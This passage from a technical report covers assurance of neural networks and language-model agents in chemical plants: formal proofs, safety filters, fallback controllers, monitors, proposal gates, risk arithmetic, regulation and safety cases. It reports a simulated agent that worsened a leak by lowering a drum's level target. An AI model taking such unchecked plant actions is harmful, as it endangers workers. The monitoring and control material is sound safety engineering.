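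Closed-loop proofs depend on such assumptions even more. For the single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool assumed that the output changes continuously and found that the same controller fails. In the drone stability tasks, the equations of motion came from a small network trained to approximate the drone, so the proofs apply only to that approximation. Engineers who proved something about a reactor in this way would also need to prove a limit on the difference between the approximation and the reactor, or at least measure it.

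Proofs about networks start from the sensor readings, not the true temperatures. Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor errors by widening the input region. If each thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C, a proof that covers a true temperature of 110 °C has to include readings from 108 to 112 °C. Engineers can also allow for a much larger error, such as a reading of 20 °C from any one thermometer. Each addition to the region makes the proof harder.

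A region defined by a simple range for each of the twelve readings includes physically impossible combinations, so the verifier may report a counterexample that no reactor could produce. Engineers can exclude these combinations, but if they wrongly exclude one that a fault can produce, the proof won't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover readings outside the region, so conventional software has to detect them and respond safely.

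Verification also can't show how often the plant will violate the proof's assumptions, so a successful proof doesn't justify entering a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of zero in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

### Will AI-written proofs change this?

Formal proof of ordinary software is much older than neural network verification, but Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that companies rarely use it in production because it is expensive. This may be changing quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

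Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points that developers already used for automated tests with random inputs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes.

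Nobody has to read all 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up along the way. People still have to read the statement the AI has proved and check that it is the one they need.

That statement is often available for conventional safety software. "Never crash" means the same thing for all 123 libraries. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published specification. The example reactor's shutdown logic has a written specification: close the feed valve if the temperature is 110 °C or higher. An AI could plausibly prove that the compiled program does this on a particular controller, including when sensors fail, if someone first built a mathematical model of that controller.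 The proof would be stronger evidence than code review and would take little effort to repeat after every change.

The same methods could prove that the estimator's arithmetic routines never crash and multiply the right numbers. But correct routines still give wrong temperatures if the weights are badly trained, and no published specification gives the correct temperature of the hottest point for each set of twelve readings. An AI could suggest properties to prove, perhaps by working through the hazard study, but engineers would still have to check whether they were true of the reactor. That can require a mixing trial or another thermometer.

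AI is already helping with the computational part of the problem. Two researchers had an AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code for Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 network verification competition. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. Better verifiers will let engineers prove properties of larger networks over wider regions than they can today. For a network as small as the estimator, computing power may already be less of an obstacle than knowing what to prove.

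## Can a plant be safe without anyone understanding the model?

When engineers can't fully trust a piece of equipment, they often limit what it can do. They can let a learned model act only within limits that simple, certified equipment enforces, so that the safety argument depends mainly on that equipment. Adelard takes this approach for nuclear sites because it considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in the AI component alone. For each hazard, the site then has to show that any output is harmless, that other equipment or people will catch a bad output in time, or that the model prevents worse risks than it adds.

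In the example reactor, this works better for the network that controls the cooling than for the one that triggers the shutdown. If the cooling network sets the valve wrongly, ordinary thermometers usually show the temperature rising. But no simple device can check the shutdown network's estimate of the hottest point, which is why the plant needs that network.

### Four ways to limit the network

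The simplest limit is a clamp, a line of conventional code or a mechanical stop that keeps the cooling valve from closing past a fixed point. Nobody has to analyse the network to know the range of valve positions, but every position in that range has to be safe in every state of the plant. That is hard here. At 90 °C the reaction gives off twice as much heat as at 80 °C, while the temperature difference that drives the cooling grows only 1.25 times if the jacket stays at 40 °C. The jacket must therefore remove 1.6 times as much heat per degree of difference. A minimum opening that just holds the reactor at 80 °C is too small at 90 °C, and one large enough for every temperature leaves the network little to control. Adelard also points out that a random number generator could satisfy the same limits, so someone still has to show that the network is useful.

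A safety filter uses a limit that changes with the state of the plant. It predicts the effect of each command and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. Suppose that near 90 °C the reaction warms the vessel by 4 °C a minute, and each percentage point of valve opening cools it by 0.08 °C a minute. To keep the temperature T at or below 90 °C one minute from now, the opening u must satisfy

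T + 4 − 0.08u ≤ 90.

At 87 °C, the filter passes a command for a 20% coolant valve opening unchanged. At 89 °C, it raises the same command to 37.5%. Reviewers can check this arithmetic without knowing why the network produced the 20% command, but they also have to check that the reactor would warm by 4 °C without cooling and that each percent of opening offsets 0.08 °C of that rise. If deposits on the jacket wall reduce the 0.08 to 0.06, a 37.5% opening lets the reactor reach 90.75 °C instead of 90 °C.

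The plant can also switch to a conventional controller. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex design, in which an advanced controller runs only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand over to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, is meant for controllers whose internals are unavailable. The handover has to come early. If the reactor can heat up by 2 °C a minute and the conventional controller needs four minutes to stop the rise, the temperature may climb another 8 °C after the switch. To keep it below the 95 °C alarm, the module has to switch before 87 °C.

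Adelard doubts that a conventional replacement will usually exist, since plants tend to use AI for tasks that ordinary automation can't do. But a fallback can be inefficient as long as it is safe. In the design that Myklebust and colleagues adapt from TR 5469, the backup is deliberately limited and does little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

The independent 110 °C shutdown backs up all of these. A plant could also let the network trigger a shutdown but never block one, so that the feed valve closes if either the ordinary thermometer or the network's estimate reaches 110 °C. An estimate that is too low then leaves the plant no worse off than before, and nobody has to claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the network. This no longer holds if the plant runs the reactor hotter because of the extra protection.

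### Adelard's monitors

Adelard's architecture surrounds the model with three kinds of monitor. The reactor examples are illustrative.

| Monitor | Example on the reactor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: are the inputs and conditions suitable? | Is the stirrer turning, and is each reading within its tested range? | For complex inputs, suitable conditions are hard to define |
| Health: does the model's internal state suggest trouble? | Does the estimate jump when one reading changes by 0.1 °C? | The check usually depends on the model itself |
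| Behaviour: are the outputs acceptable? | Is the valve opening within the filter's limit? | Nobody can list every wrong output |

The monitors compare the plant's state with three regions. The operational envelope covers normal operation, the safe region covers every state in which the system remains safe, and the effective region covers the states in which the model's developers have shown that it works. If the reactor leaves the envelope but stays within the other two regions, it may recover without help, but the monitors should intervene once it leaves either of those two. For example, a reactor at 82 °C whose stirrer has just stopped may still be safe, but it is outside the effective region if nobody tested the model in that state. The monitors should then hand over control before the temperature rises.

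The effective region is the hardest to establish. Adelard acknowledges that a model may fail in isolated cases inside it, so a monitor that relies only on this region can miss dangerous errors. Adelard also warns against treating a model's reported confidence as a probability, so 98% confidence in a network's estimates does not by itself justify a PFD of 0.02.

### Detecting unfamiliar readings

An environment monitor can also check whether readings fit together in the usual way. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, do this in a simulated plant with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds how measurements normally vary together. It produces two numbers. T² measures how far the readings have moved along their usual pattern, and Q measures how far they have departed from it. For two thermocouples that always agree, average 80 °C and have a standard deviation of 2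 °C, a simplified version is

T² = [(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 80]² / 4 and Q = (x₁ − x₂)² / 2.

| Situation | x₁, x₂ | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor overheats, both sensors work | 112, 112 | 256 | 0 |
| Reactor overheats, sensor 1 comes loose | 20, 112 | 49 | 4,232 |
| Hot spot of 112 °C away from both sensors | 80, 80 | 0 | 0 |

The method easily detects the first two problems but not the third, because neither instrument responds to the hot spot.

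Vyas and Mercangöz fitted their monitor to 3,040 samples of normal operation, using 34 measurements and eight controller outputs. In four tests, it detected a failed pump, a loss of cooling and a biased pressure sensor within two minutes, and a slowly failing vent valve in 8.5 minutes.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on the training data matching what the plant will encounter. If a thermometer was already faulty when the training data were recorded, a detector will treat its faulty readings as normal. A simple rule that hands over control when the stirrer's power drops avoids this problem, but only if someone thinks to write that rule in advance.

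Some models may be too complex for conventional monitors, and Adelard expects other AI systems to monitor those. Myklebust and colleagues also allow a learned monitoring component, but recommend that a human supervise it. A learned monitor needs its own evidence, because it may not detect the main model's mistakes.

### More demands on the same shutdown

Even a perfectly independent shutdown gives less protection if the learned controller makes it act more often. With a PFD of 0.005 and 0.1 demands a year, it fails dangerously

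0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year,

or once in 2,000 years. If the learned controller raises demands to 0.5 a year, the figure becomes 0.0025, or once in 400 years, although nobody has changed the shutdown. With the operator and the relief valve each failing one time in ten, the vessel bursts 0.000025 times a year, 2.5 times the tolerable frequency.

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD no longer works above one demand a year. Suppose the PFD of 0.005 comes from a valve that seizes once in 100 years and is tested annually. With ten demands a year, the multiplication gives 0.05 accidents a year, or one in 20 years. But if someone repairs the valve after each failure, it can't cause accidents more often than it seizes. The multiplication gives too high a rate because the PFD is calculated as if a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, whereas frequent demands reveal it sooner.

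Engineers therefore use the rate of dangerous failures, which for this valve is 0.01 a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That rate falls in the SIL 1 band of the hourly table in IEC (2003), the first edition of IEC 61511, whereas a PFD of 0.005 counts as SIL 2. A controller that relies on the shutdown more than once a year can therefore lower the shutdown's rating even if its components stay the same.

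Frequent demands don't limit systematic failures in this way. If the shutdown's thermometer is too far from a hot spot to detect it, the shutdown fails every time that hot spot forms. A learned controller may also cause kinds of overheating that the hazard study didn't cover, and the PFD of 0.005 may not apply to those.

### How good may a plant assume its controller is?

Under IEC 61511, if a control system that doesn't conform to the standard can cause a demand on a protection layer, a plant may not assume that the system's dangerous failure rate is lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years. HSE's guidance sets the same limit. Kenexis explains that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 keeps this limit and that most companies round it to 0.1 failures a year.

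Engineers often complain that the figure of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour is too pessimistic. Kenexis agrees, since a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year at that rate. But SIL 1 also begins at that rate for a function that acts continuously, so anyone who claims a lower rate has to design the controller as a safety-rated one. The margin also allows for people who leave a loop in manual mode or change it without a formal review.

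If the reactor loses its cooling water 0.1 times a year and its controller fails dangerously another 0.1 times, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year.

This only just meets the target. But 0.1 a year is the lowest dangerous failure rate a plant may assume for an ordinary controller, and a learned controller won't necessarily achieve it. If the network actually fails dangerously once every two years, the total is 0.6 initiating events a year, and the vessel bursts three times as often as the target allows.

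The same standard limits the credit a plant can claim for clamps and filters. Under the 2016 edition, a plant can claim that a protection layer in the ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of at most 10. Kenexis adds that a plant should generally claim no credit for a control loop whose failure started the event. A filter running on the same controller as the network may therefore get no credit when that controller's failure starts the event. To claim more than a factor of 10, the plant has to build the filter to the standard's requirements.

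### When control and shutdown share a thermometer

The estimator uses all four vessel thermometers, so a plant could easily let the shutdown share one of them. Suppose this thermometer drifts low once in 50 years, and the network responds by closing the cooling valve. The drift both causes the overheating and disables the shutdown, so the shutdown fails 0.02 times a year, 40 times the original 0.0005. Preventing the network from sending commands to the safety controller wouldn't help, because the fault is in the thermometer. IEC 61511 forbids this sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

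Separate thermometers can still have a common-cause failure, for instance if a technician calibrates both against the same faulty reference. If one drift in twenty affects both, this adds 0.001 failures a year, which is still twice the original figure.

### Unnecessary shutdowns

Nobody would long tolerate a detector that stopped the plant at every odd reading, even if it were safe in one sense. Vyas and Mercangöz set each threshold so that no more than about 1% of normal samples exceed it. With a sample every half minute, that could mean 29 false warnings a day, so they require three high samples in a row before a warning. If successive samples were independent, chance alone would cause a false warning about once a year. Real disturbances, such as a warm afternoon, last much longer than 90 seconds, so a plant should expect false warnings more often than that.

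IEC 61511 requires designers to specify how many unnecessary shutdowns they will accept. A milder first response can avoid some of them. After a full shutdown of a fired heater, operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners. Kenexis describes plants that first turn the burners down to a minimum flame when flow through the tubes drops, and delay the full shutdown if the tubes can survive the wait. The reactor's protection system could first open the cooling fully and halve the feed. The operators would then have less reason to disable the protection, as the staff at the alumina plant did before the 1999 explosion.

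### The operator as the last check

Many designs hand control to a person when something goes wrong with the model, but that person may have little time to act. Suppose the reactor is heating up at 1 °C a minute when the alarm sounds at 95 °C. If the heating rate doubles every 10 °C, as heat production does, the reactor reaches 110 °C after about nine minutes, rather than the fifteen it would take at a constant rate. If the initial rate is 3 °C a minute, the operator has only about three minutes.

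Adelard distinguishes between detecting, controlling and explaining an error. This is useful because the operator can switch to conventional control without first explaining the network's mistake. The interface should make that switch quick, and the fallback should be safe without further adjustment.

The operator also has to take the warning seriously. If a monitor raises one false warning a day and a real emergency occurs once in ten years, the operator gets about 3,650 false warnings for every real one. Adelard expects people to start ignoring a system like that. Operators can also come to trust a model too much while it handles easy cases, and keep trusting it when conditions change.

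Operators' skill is harder to preserve. At Yokkaichi, operators made a manual adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year. With the learned controller making these adjustments, they get far less practice for when they have to take over. Regular periods of manual control could keep their skills up, though the plant would run somewhat less efficiently. Without this or something similar, there is little reason to assume that operators will still respond correctly nine times in ten.

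If the plant relies on an operator to act when the shutdown system detects a dangerous fault in itself, IEC 61511 treats the alarm as part of that system. The alarm then has to be independent of the ordinary control system, so it cannot exist only on the learned controller's screen.

### Judging advice from a language model

A language-model agent is harder to limit than a valve controller because it may propose a whole plan. ADMITBench evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. An agent may correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend a dangerous action, or it may be unsure of the cause and sensibly ask an operator to take over.

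The agent submits a structured record of its proposal, which must pass five gates. Fixed rules and simulations apply them, not another language model.

| Gate | Question | Example of a failure on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | It names a valve that doesn't exist |
| T1 | Do valid, current data support it? | It relies on a thermometer already marked as faulty |
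| T2 | Does it address the hazard or pass the decision upward? | It treats overheating as a quality problem |
| T3 | Do the agent's authority and the procedures allow it? | It skips a required check |
| T4 | Are the predicted consequences acceptable? | The simulated temperature passes 110 °C |

A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, so a clear explanation can't make up for bad evidence. Step T5 then ranks acceptable proposals by usefulness, and T6 keeps a record for auditors. The rules also depend on whether the plant has authorized the agent to advise, to propose limited actions for human approval, or to act within a fixed envelope. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate" are all valid answers.

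The gates depend on an accurate plant description. If an engineer enters the wrong temperature limit, the software will apply it every time. The first release covers a cooled stirred reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same project. Misra and colleagues stress that passing the gates doesn't authorise anyone to use an agent in a plant, and that they haven't tested how operators respond to the advice.

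### What happened when agents ran a simulated plant

OperAItor, by Vyas and Mercangöz, uses the gates from ADMITBench, which they also worked on. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and separates the products by distillation. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps and 11 independent interlocks, which are automatic protective actions. Six of them stop the plant. Agents may, for example, change targets within set ranges, start a spare pump or request emergency cooling, but they can't override an interlock.

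The researchers tested 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then ran four small language models with five ways of checking proposals. The first only confirmed that a command was executable, the second had the model judge its own proposal, and the third simulated the result on a digital twin, a copy of the plant model. The other two used the ADMITBench gates, one with the simulation in T4 and one without it.

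| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Executable only | Model as judge | Digital twin | Gates T0–T3 | Gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

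Every combination did better than no agent, but no method of checking was consistently best. Differences of one or two stops mean little, because the researchers ran each combination only once per scenario. The least convincing check was using the same model as judge, which did worse than no further check in two of the five rows. The gates helped Llama most, possibly because filling in the record prompted it to act. Without the gates, Llama did nothing in four scenarios where it only had to start a spare pump.

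Agents could also make a fault worse. When a drum was leaking, one unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, instead of 36. In a separate test, the gates blocked 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals.

Several conditions favoured the agents. The digital twin matched the plant perfectly, and the interlocks used the true state of the plant instead of sensor readings. The simulation paused while an agent computed each decision. Mistral with the digital twin averaged 405 seconds per decision, almost as long as the seven minutes it took one failed pump to stop the plant. The simulated reaction absorbs heat, so it can't run away like the one in the example reactor.

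Most of the stops are demands on the interlocks, so the results also affect the demand-rate calculation. In a plant with 0.1 demands a year, reducing stops from 18 to 7, or by about 61%, would prevent about 0.06 demands a year. An agent that caused one extra demand every 16 years would cancel the benefit. OperAItor can't test whether an agent would do that, because every scenario starts with a fault, and a real agent would spend most of its time in a plant where nothing is wrong.

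## What do regulators ask for, and how would an operator argue the case?

Even if an independent shutdown makes a learned controller safe enough, the plant's operator still has to convince a regulator. The four legal systems compared here apply general safety law to learned models in chemical plants, and none has a law written specifically for this use. They differ in who has to show what.

| | Who has to show it | What they have to show |
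|---|---|---|
| Britain | The site's operator | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Norway (petroleum) | The operating company | Barriers that contain AI meet the same requirements as any other barrier |
| European Union | Suppliers of certain products, and the site's operator | The product meets its safety rules, and the site takes all necessary measures against major accidents |
| United States | The employer | It has analysed the hazards, followed good engineering practice and reviewed each change |

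### Britain sets a goal

British law mostly sets objectives and leaves the method to whoever creates the risk. HSE therefore applies the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 to AI as it would to any other technology. A company must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk justifies. Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must also submit a safety report.

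This test compares the network with its alternatives. If the operator could find the reactor's hot spot by adding four thermometers, for less than it costs to justify the network, an inspector could reasonably ask why the operator chose the network.

The law does not ban learned models or specify how much evidence is enough. HSE plans to publish guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI.

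British research on this question has given operators little to use so far. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, the UK AI Security Institute announced seed grants of up to £200,000 for 20 projects, including SAFEHAZ (Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments), run by HSE's research centre and the firm Emlyn Square. HSE now lists research on AI and process safety, supported by the same institute, as completed, but no findings appear to be public. A newer project, ThinkSHARP, studies how leaving some of their thinking to AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to take part in the project's survey in March. The results could help a plant judge whether operators who use a learned model still respond correctly to nine alarms in ten.

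### Norway spells out independence

Havtil, which regulates Norway's petroleum industry, also has technology-neutral rules, but it has written to companies explaining how they apply to AI. Several points bear directly on the hottest-point estimator:

- Where the rules require a shutdown or gas-detection system to be independent, it must stay independent when it contains AI.
- Test criteria must cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation.
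- The company must hold technical documentation, which may cover the data, training and testing, and make it available to the regulator.
- The screen must tell users about the limits and uncertainty of the results.
- A maintenance programme must find and correct the model's failure modes and biases.

The rule on testing is the hardest for the estimator to meet, because the plant has few records of overheating. The operator may also have difficulty documenting a model from an outside vendor. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* calls the opacity of AI supply chains "a structural barrier to safety", partly because buyers often can't find out where the training data came from.

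Havtil thinks too little is known about AI in safety-related systems to make confident decisions, so it says companies should apply the precautionary principle. It refers them to a 2024 report by DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, on the risks of developing and using AI in the petroleum industry, especially major accidents. Havtil expects companies to use such reports in their own risk management, as well as the regulations.

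### In the European Union, it depends on the equipment

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, bans some AI systems and, among those it allows, puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

AI is high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production in general. AI is also high-risk under product law if an outside body has to assess a regulated product and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it.

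Machinery, such as pumps, compressors and stirrers, is one of several kinds of regulated product in a chemical plant. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act's product list. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations and leaves AI in machines to machinery law.

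The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It isn't clear whether that includes a network whose weights no longer change. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add further AI safeguards, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Ståhl and Romani, both trade unionists, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain until then. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but those standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

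The rules differ for a reactor vessel under pressure, because the Omnibus moved only machinery and left the Pressure Equipment Directive on the Act's original list. Under the directive, a temperature switch that shuts equipment down at its safe limit is a safety accessory, which usually needs an outside assessment. A network sold to do the same job would therefore probably be high-risk. A shutdown system that the operator assembles on site may fall outside the directive, so the operator would need legal advice.

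The supplier of a high-risk system must show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, kept technical documentation, provided for logging and human oversight, and achieved appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't specify what probability of failure on demand (PFD) would count as "appropriate". Harmonised standards should eventually make the term more concrete, and a supplier that follows them is legally presumed to comply. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published.

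| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, by the date set when the EU adopted it |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in listed uses, such as gas supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment |

Operators' duties under the Seveso III Directive on major-accident hazards don't depend on these dates. The directive already requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, whether or not the AI Act classifies a model as high-risk.

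### The United States regulates the process of deciding

The main American rule is the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992. It doesn't mention machine-learning models. An employer must analyse the hazards of each covered process by HAZOP or a comparable method and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The employer must also keep written operating procedures, inspect and test controls, alarms and interlocks, and review safety before starting up a new or significantly modified process.

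The employer must also document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA has accepted the American standard ISA 84 as an example of such practice for safety instrumented systems. ISA 84 is now the American version of IEC 61511, so the exclusion of AI from general-purpose safety controllers can apply to American plants too. An employer could follow another recognised practice, but it would be hard to find one that covers a learned model in a shutdown system.

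The rule covers only processes with enough of a listed chemical or a flammable material. Many chemicals that can undergo runaway reactions aren't on the list, so the example reactor could fall outside the rule. The employer would still have a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards.

### A staged approach for nuclear sites

Nuclear plants have stricter rules than chemical plants, but their regulators face the same problem. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, proposes starting with the least critical uses and learning from them. Its reactor examples are illustrative.

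| Stage | Condition | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | The model can't interfere with safety functions | A network predicts when a pump needs maintenance |
| Risk that other equipment can bound | Conventional monitors or backups catch most failures | A network can trigger a shutdown, but the ordinary shutdown remains |
| Risk that is hard to bound | Failures are hard to detect, but their consequences are tolerable | A network controls the feed, a readable model can veto it, and stopping the feed is always safe |
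| Safety-critical | Failure would seriously affect a safety function | A network is the only trigger for the shutdown |

Adelard rates risk by the impact of a failure and by how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it. If a failure would have a significant impact on a safety function, the risk is medium when they would notice it and high when they wouldn't. For example, the error in an estimate of 95 °C when the hottest point is 110 °C is hard to notice because the estimate looks plausible. The rating leaves out how often failures occur because Adelard considers this hard to determine for learned models. The scheme is therefore a reasonable way to decide which projects to try first, but it can't show that a plant meets a target of one burst vessel in 100,000 years.

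Advisory models get a low autonomy rating, with a warning that one could still be high-risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. The advisory estimator therefore fits the first stage only if operators respond to the 95 °C alarm regardless of the estimate.

Adelard says the nuclear industry is early in a first phase of research lasting one to two years. Adelard expects regulators to accept the first models in low-integrity uses within one to five years, and to be able to consider more critical systems within three to ten years. These planning estimates depend on how much the industry wants such systems and how fast research proceeds.

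### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole plant and divides that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can check. Laws differ in whether they require a document called a safety case, but an operator could use the same argument in a British safety report or to support an American hazard analysis.

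The stated use needs more detail for a learned model than for a valve. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows an idea from self-driving cars called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work properly. For the estimator, it could specify three recipes, a range of vessel temperatures, a turning stirrer and twelve working instruments. Any other conditions are outside the domain, and the safety case has to cover what the plant does in them.

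Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its developers intended. For example, "Estimate the hottest temperature to within 3 °C" is a system requirement, while "Never cause an operator to ignore a real alarm" is a safety requirement, which concerns the screen and the operator as well as the network. Khlaaf rejects methods based on random hardware failures, such as failure modes and effects analysis, because they don't reveal design faults. But Khlaaf's alternative still multiplies the severity of each hazard by its probability, and leaves open how to find that probability for a learned model.

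In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby apply lessons from aircraft and other critical systems to AI. They ask what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality affects development, and how much people should trust it. They worry that developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. For the reactor, a case that covered only the 1,505 weights would leave out the operator. They also stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that applying everyday methods more often doesn't make them rigorous enough.

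### The case for advice

Suppose the estimate appears only on the operator's screen, and the independent shutdown has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005. The main claim is that the display doesn't raise the frequency of vessel bursts above once in 100,000 years.

Let *a* be the share of overheating events in which a low estimate persuades an operator not to act who otherwise would have. Without the display, the operator fails one time in ten, so the chance of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.9*a*. With a loss of cooling once in ten years and a relief valve that fails one time in ten, the plant meets its target if

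0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9*a*) × 0.005 × 0.1 ≤ 0.00001 per year,

which means that *a* can be at most 0.11. If the estimate is dangerously low in one overheating event out of five, operators would have to believe it in more than half of those events to break the limit. The radiologists with heatmaps in the earlier experiment accepted 49% of wrong scores. Operators who did the same would still leave the reactor just within its target.

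| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The network can't affect the alarm or shutdown | Drawings and inspection show separate thermometers, controllers and power supplies | Independent protection |
| The shutdown's PFD is at most 0.005 | Failure rates and proof tests | Independent protection |
| Operators miss at most one overheating event in five | Simulator trials that include low estimates | Tests |
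| The estimate disappears when the stirrer stops or a reading leaves its tested range | Checks on a few lines of conventional code | Proof and tests |
| The estimate is accurate enough to be useful | Comparison with a temporary rod of thermometers | Tests |
| The network doesn't rely on a misleading input | Feature attribution, followed up by engineers | Explanation |

The operator trials are manageable. If operators miss no more than 13 of 100 simulated overheating events, the plant can rule out a miss rate above one in five with 95% confidence. Operators with a true miss rate of one in ten would pass about 88% of the time. The trials have to include low estimates in realistic proportions, and operators will probably be more alert in a simulator than on a quiet night shift.

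If the explanation turned out to be wrong, the main claim would still hold, because it already allows for an estimate that is wrong in one event out of five. The claim would fail if the shutdown had a PFD of 0.01, because there would be no margin for even one misled operator. The plant would then have to improve the shutdown or show that the estimate helps operators at least as often as it misleads them.

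The case also covers only the change the display makes. If a hot spot forms where no thermometer can detect it, the alarm and the shutdown may both miss it, with or without the network.

### Where the case for the shutdown breaks

Now suppose the network's estimate is the only trigger for the shutdown. The main claim is that the shutdown fails no more than once in 100 demands, a probability of 0.01. After allowing for valve failures, the network can account for at most 0.005 of that 0.01, as calculated earlier.

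| Supporting claim | Rests on | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The valve closes when the controller tells it to | Failure rates and proof tests | Yes, within its PFD |
| The controller calculates the estimate correctly and never crashes | Proof | Yes, if someone proves it for the installed program |
| If any vessel thermometer reads at least 110 °C, so does the estimate | Proof | Yes, if the verifier succeeds |
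| The network uses its inputs for sensible reasons | Explanation | Only for the states that engineers examined |
| The network is dangerously wrong in at most one overheating event out of 200 | Simulated accidents | No |
| The developers kept systematic faults low enough for SIL 2 | Traceability and review | No |

The fifth claim is where the argument breaks first. If a failed stirrer causes one overheating event in five, the network can be wrong in at most

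0.005 / 0.2 = 2.5%

of stirrer failures, even if it is never wrong otherwise. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 119 stirrer failures without a dangerous estimate. A simulator could run them in about two hours, and engineers could check its model of an unstirred vessel with a harmless liquid and an electric heater. They still wouldn't have tested the real reaction, or any cause of overheating that nobody thought of.

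If the network does fail whenever the stirrer does, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002 per year,

before counting the valve. That is 20 times the tolerable frequency.

Neither the proof about the thermometers nor the explanations can fill this gap, since they don't cover a hot spot away from the thermometers in an unstirred vessel.

An operator could repair the case by adding a conventional trip that closes the feed valve whenever the stirrer's power drops. This would remove the known flaw, but the claim about stirrer failures would then depend on the new trip, and the network would still have to handle every other hot spot. The operator could instead use the arrangement described earlier, in which the network can only add shutdowns to the ordinary ones and so needs no PFD. Adelard notes that such a network still needs some assurance, since false trips stop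 the plant. The operator also couldn't claim credit for protection against hot spots that the thermometers miss, which was the reason for using the network.

### Retraining is a change to the plant

Management of change is the procedure that stops people from altering a plant without reviewing the consequences. Under the American rule, before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before start-up.

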